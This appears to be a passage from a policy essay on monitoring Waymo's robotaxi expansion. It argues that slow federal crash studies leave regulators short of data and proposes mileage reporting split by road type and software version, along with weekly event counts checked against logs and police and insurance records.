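Staged release depends on monitoring, and IIHS has warned that federal crash reporting isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Nobody can apply a rule such as "five injury crashes in 2 million miles" to a company that doesn't disclose its miles or how many of them a human supervised.

The crash reports also take a long time to interpret, because researchers have to judge which ones are comparable with human crashes. The institute's study came out almost 19 months after the period it covered ended. At its present pace, Waymo's fleet would drive more than 300 million miles in that time. The study is valuable for judging Waymo's past record, but a regulator couldn't use the same process to decide whether to pause a release next week.

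California's new rules require companies to report their mileage, which fills the most important gap in the data, though only for one state. The data would be more useful if companies also had to split the miles by road type and software version. Otherwise, a bad update could go unnoticed among the miles driven with the old software, as could a freeway problem among the much larger number of city miles.

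Companies will nearly always know about a problem before regulators do. Waymo restricted its own freeway driving the day after the May incidents, long before any federal crash study could have prompted it to. A regulator could get this information early by requiring weekly counts of the agreed events, then checking a sample against the cars' logs, police reports and insurance claims. If a company won't provide those counts, the regulator should keep the company's fleet small, because nobody outside the company could tell when to stop the fleet.
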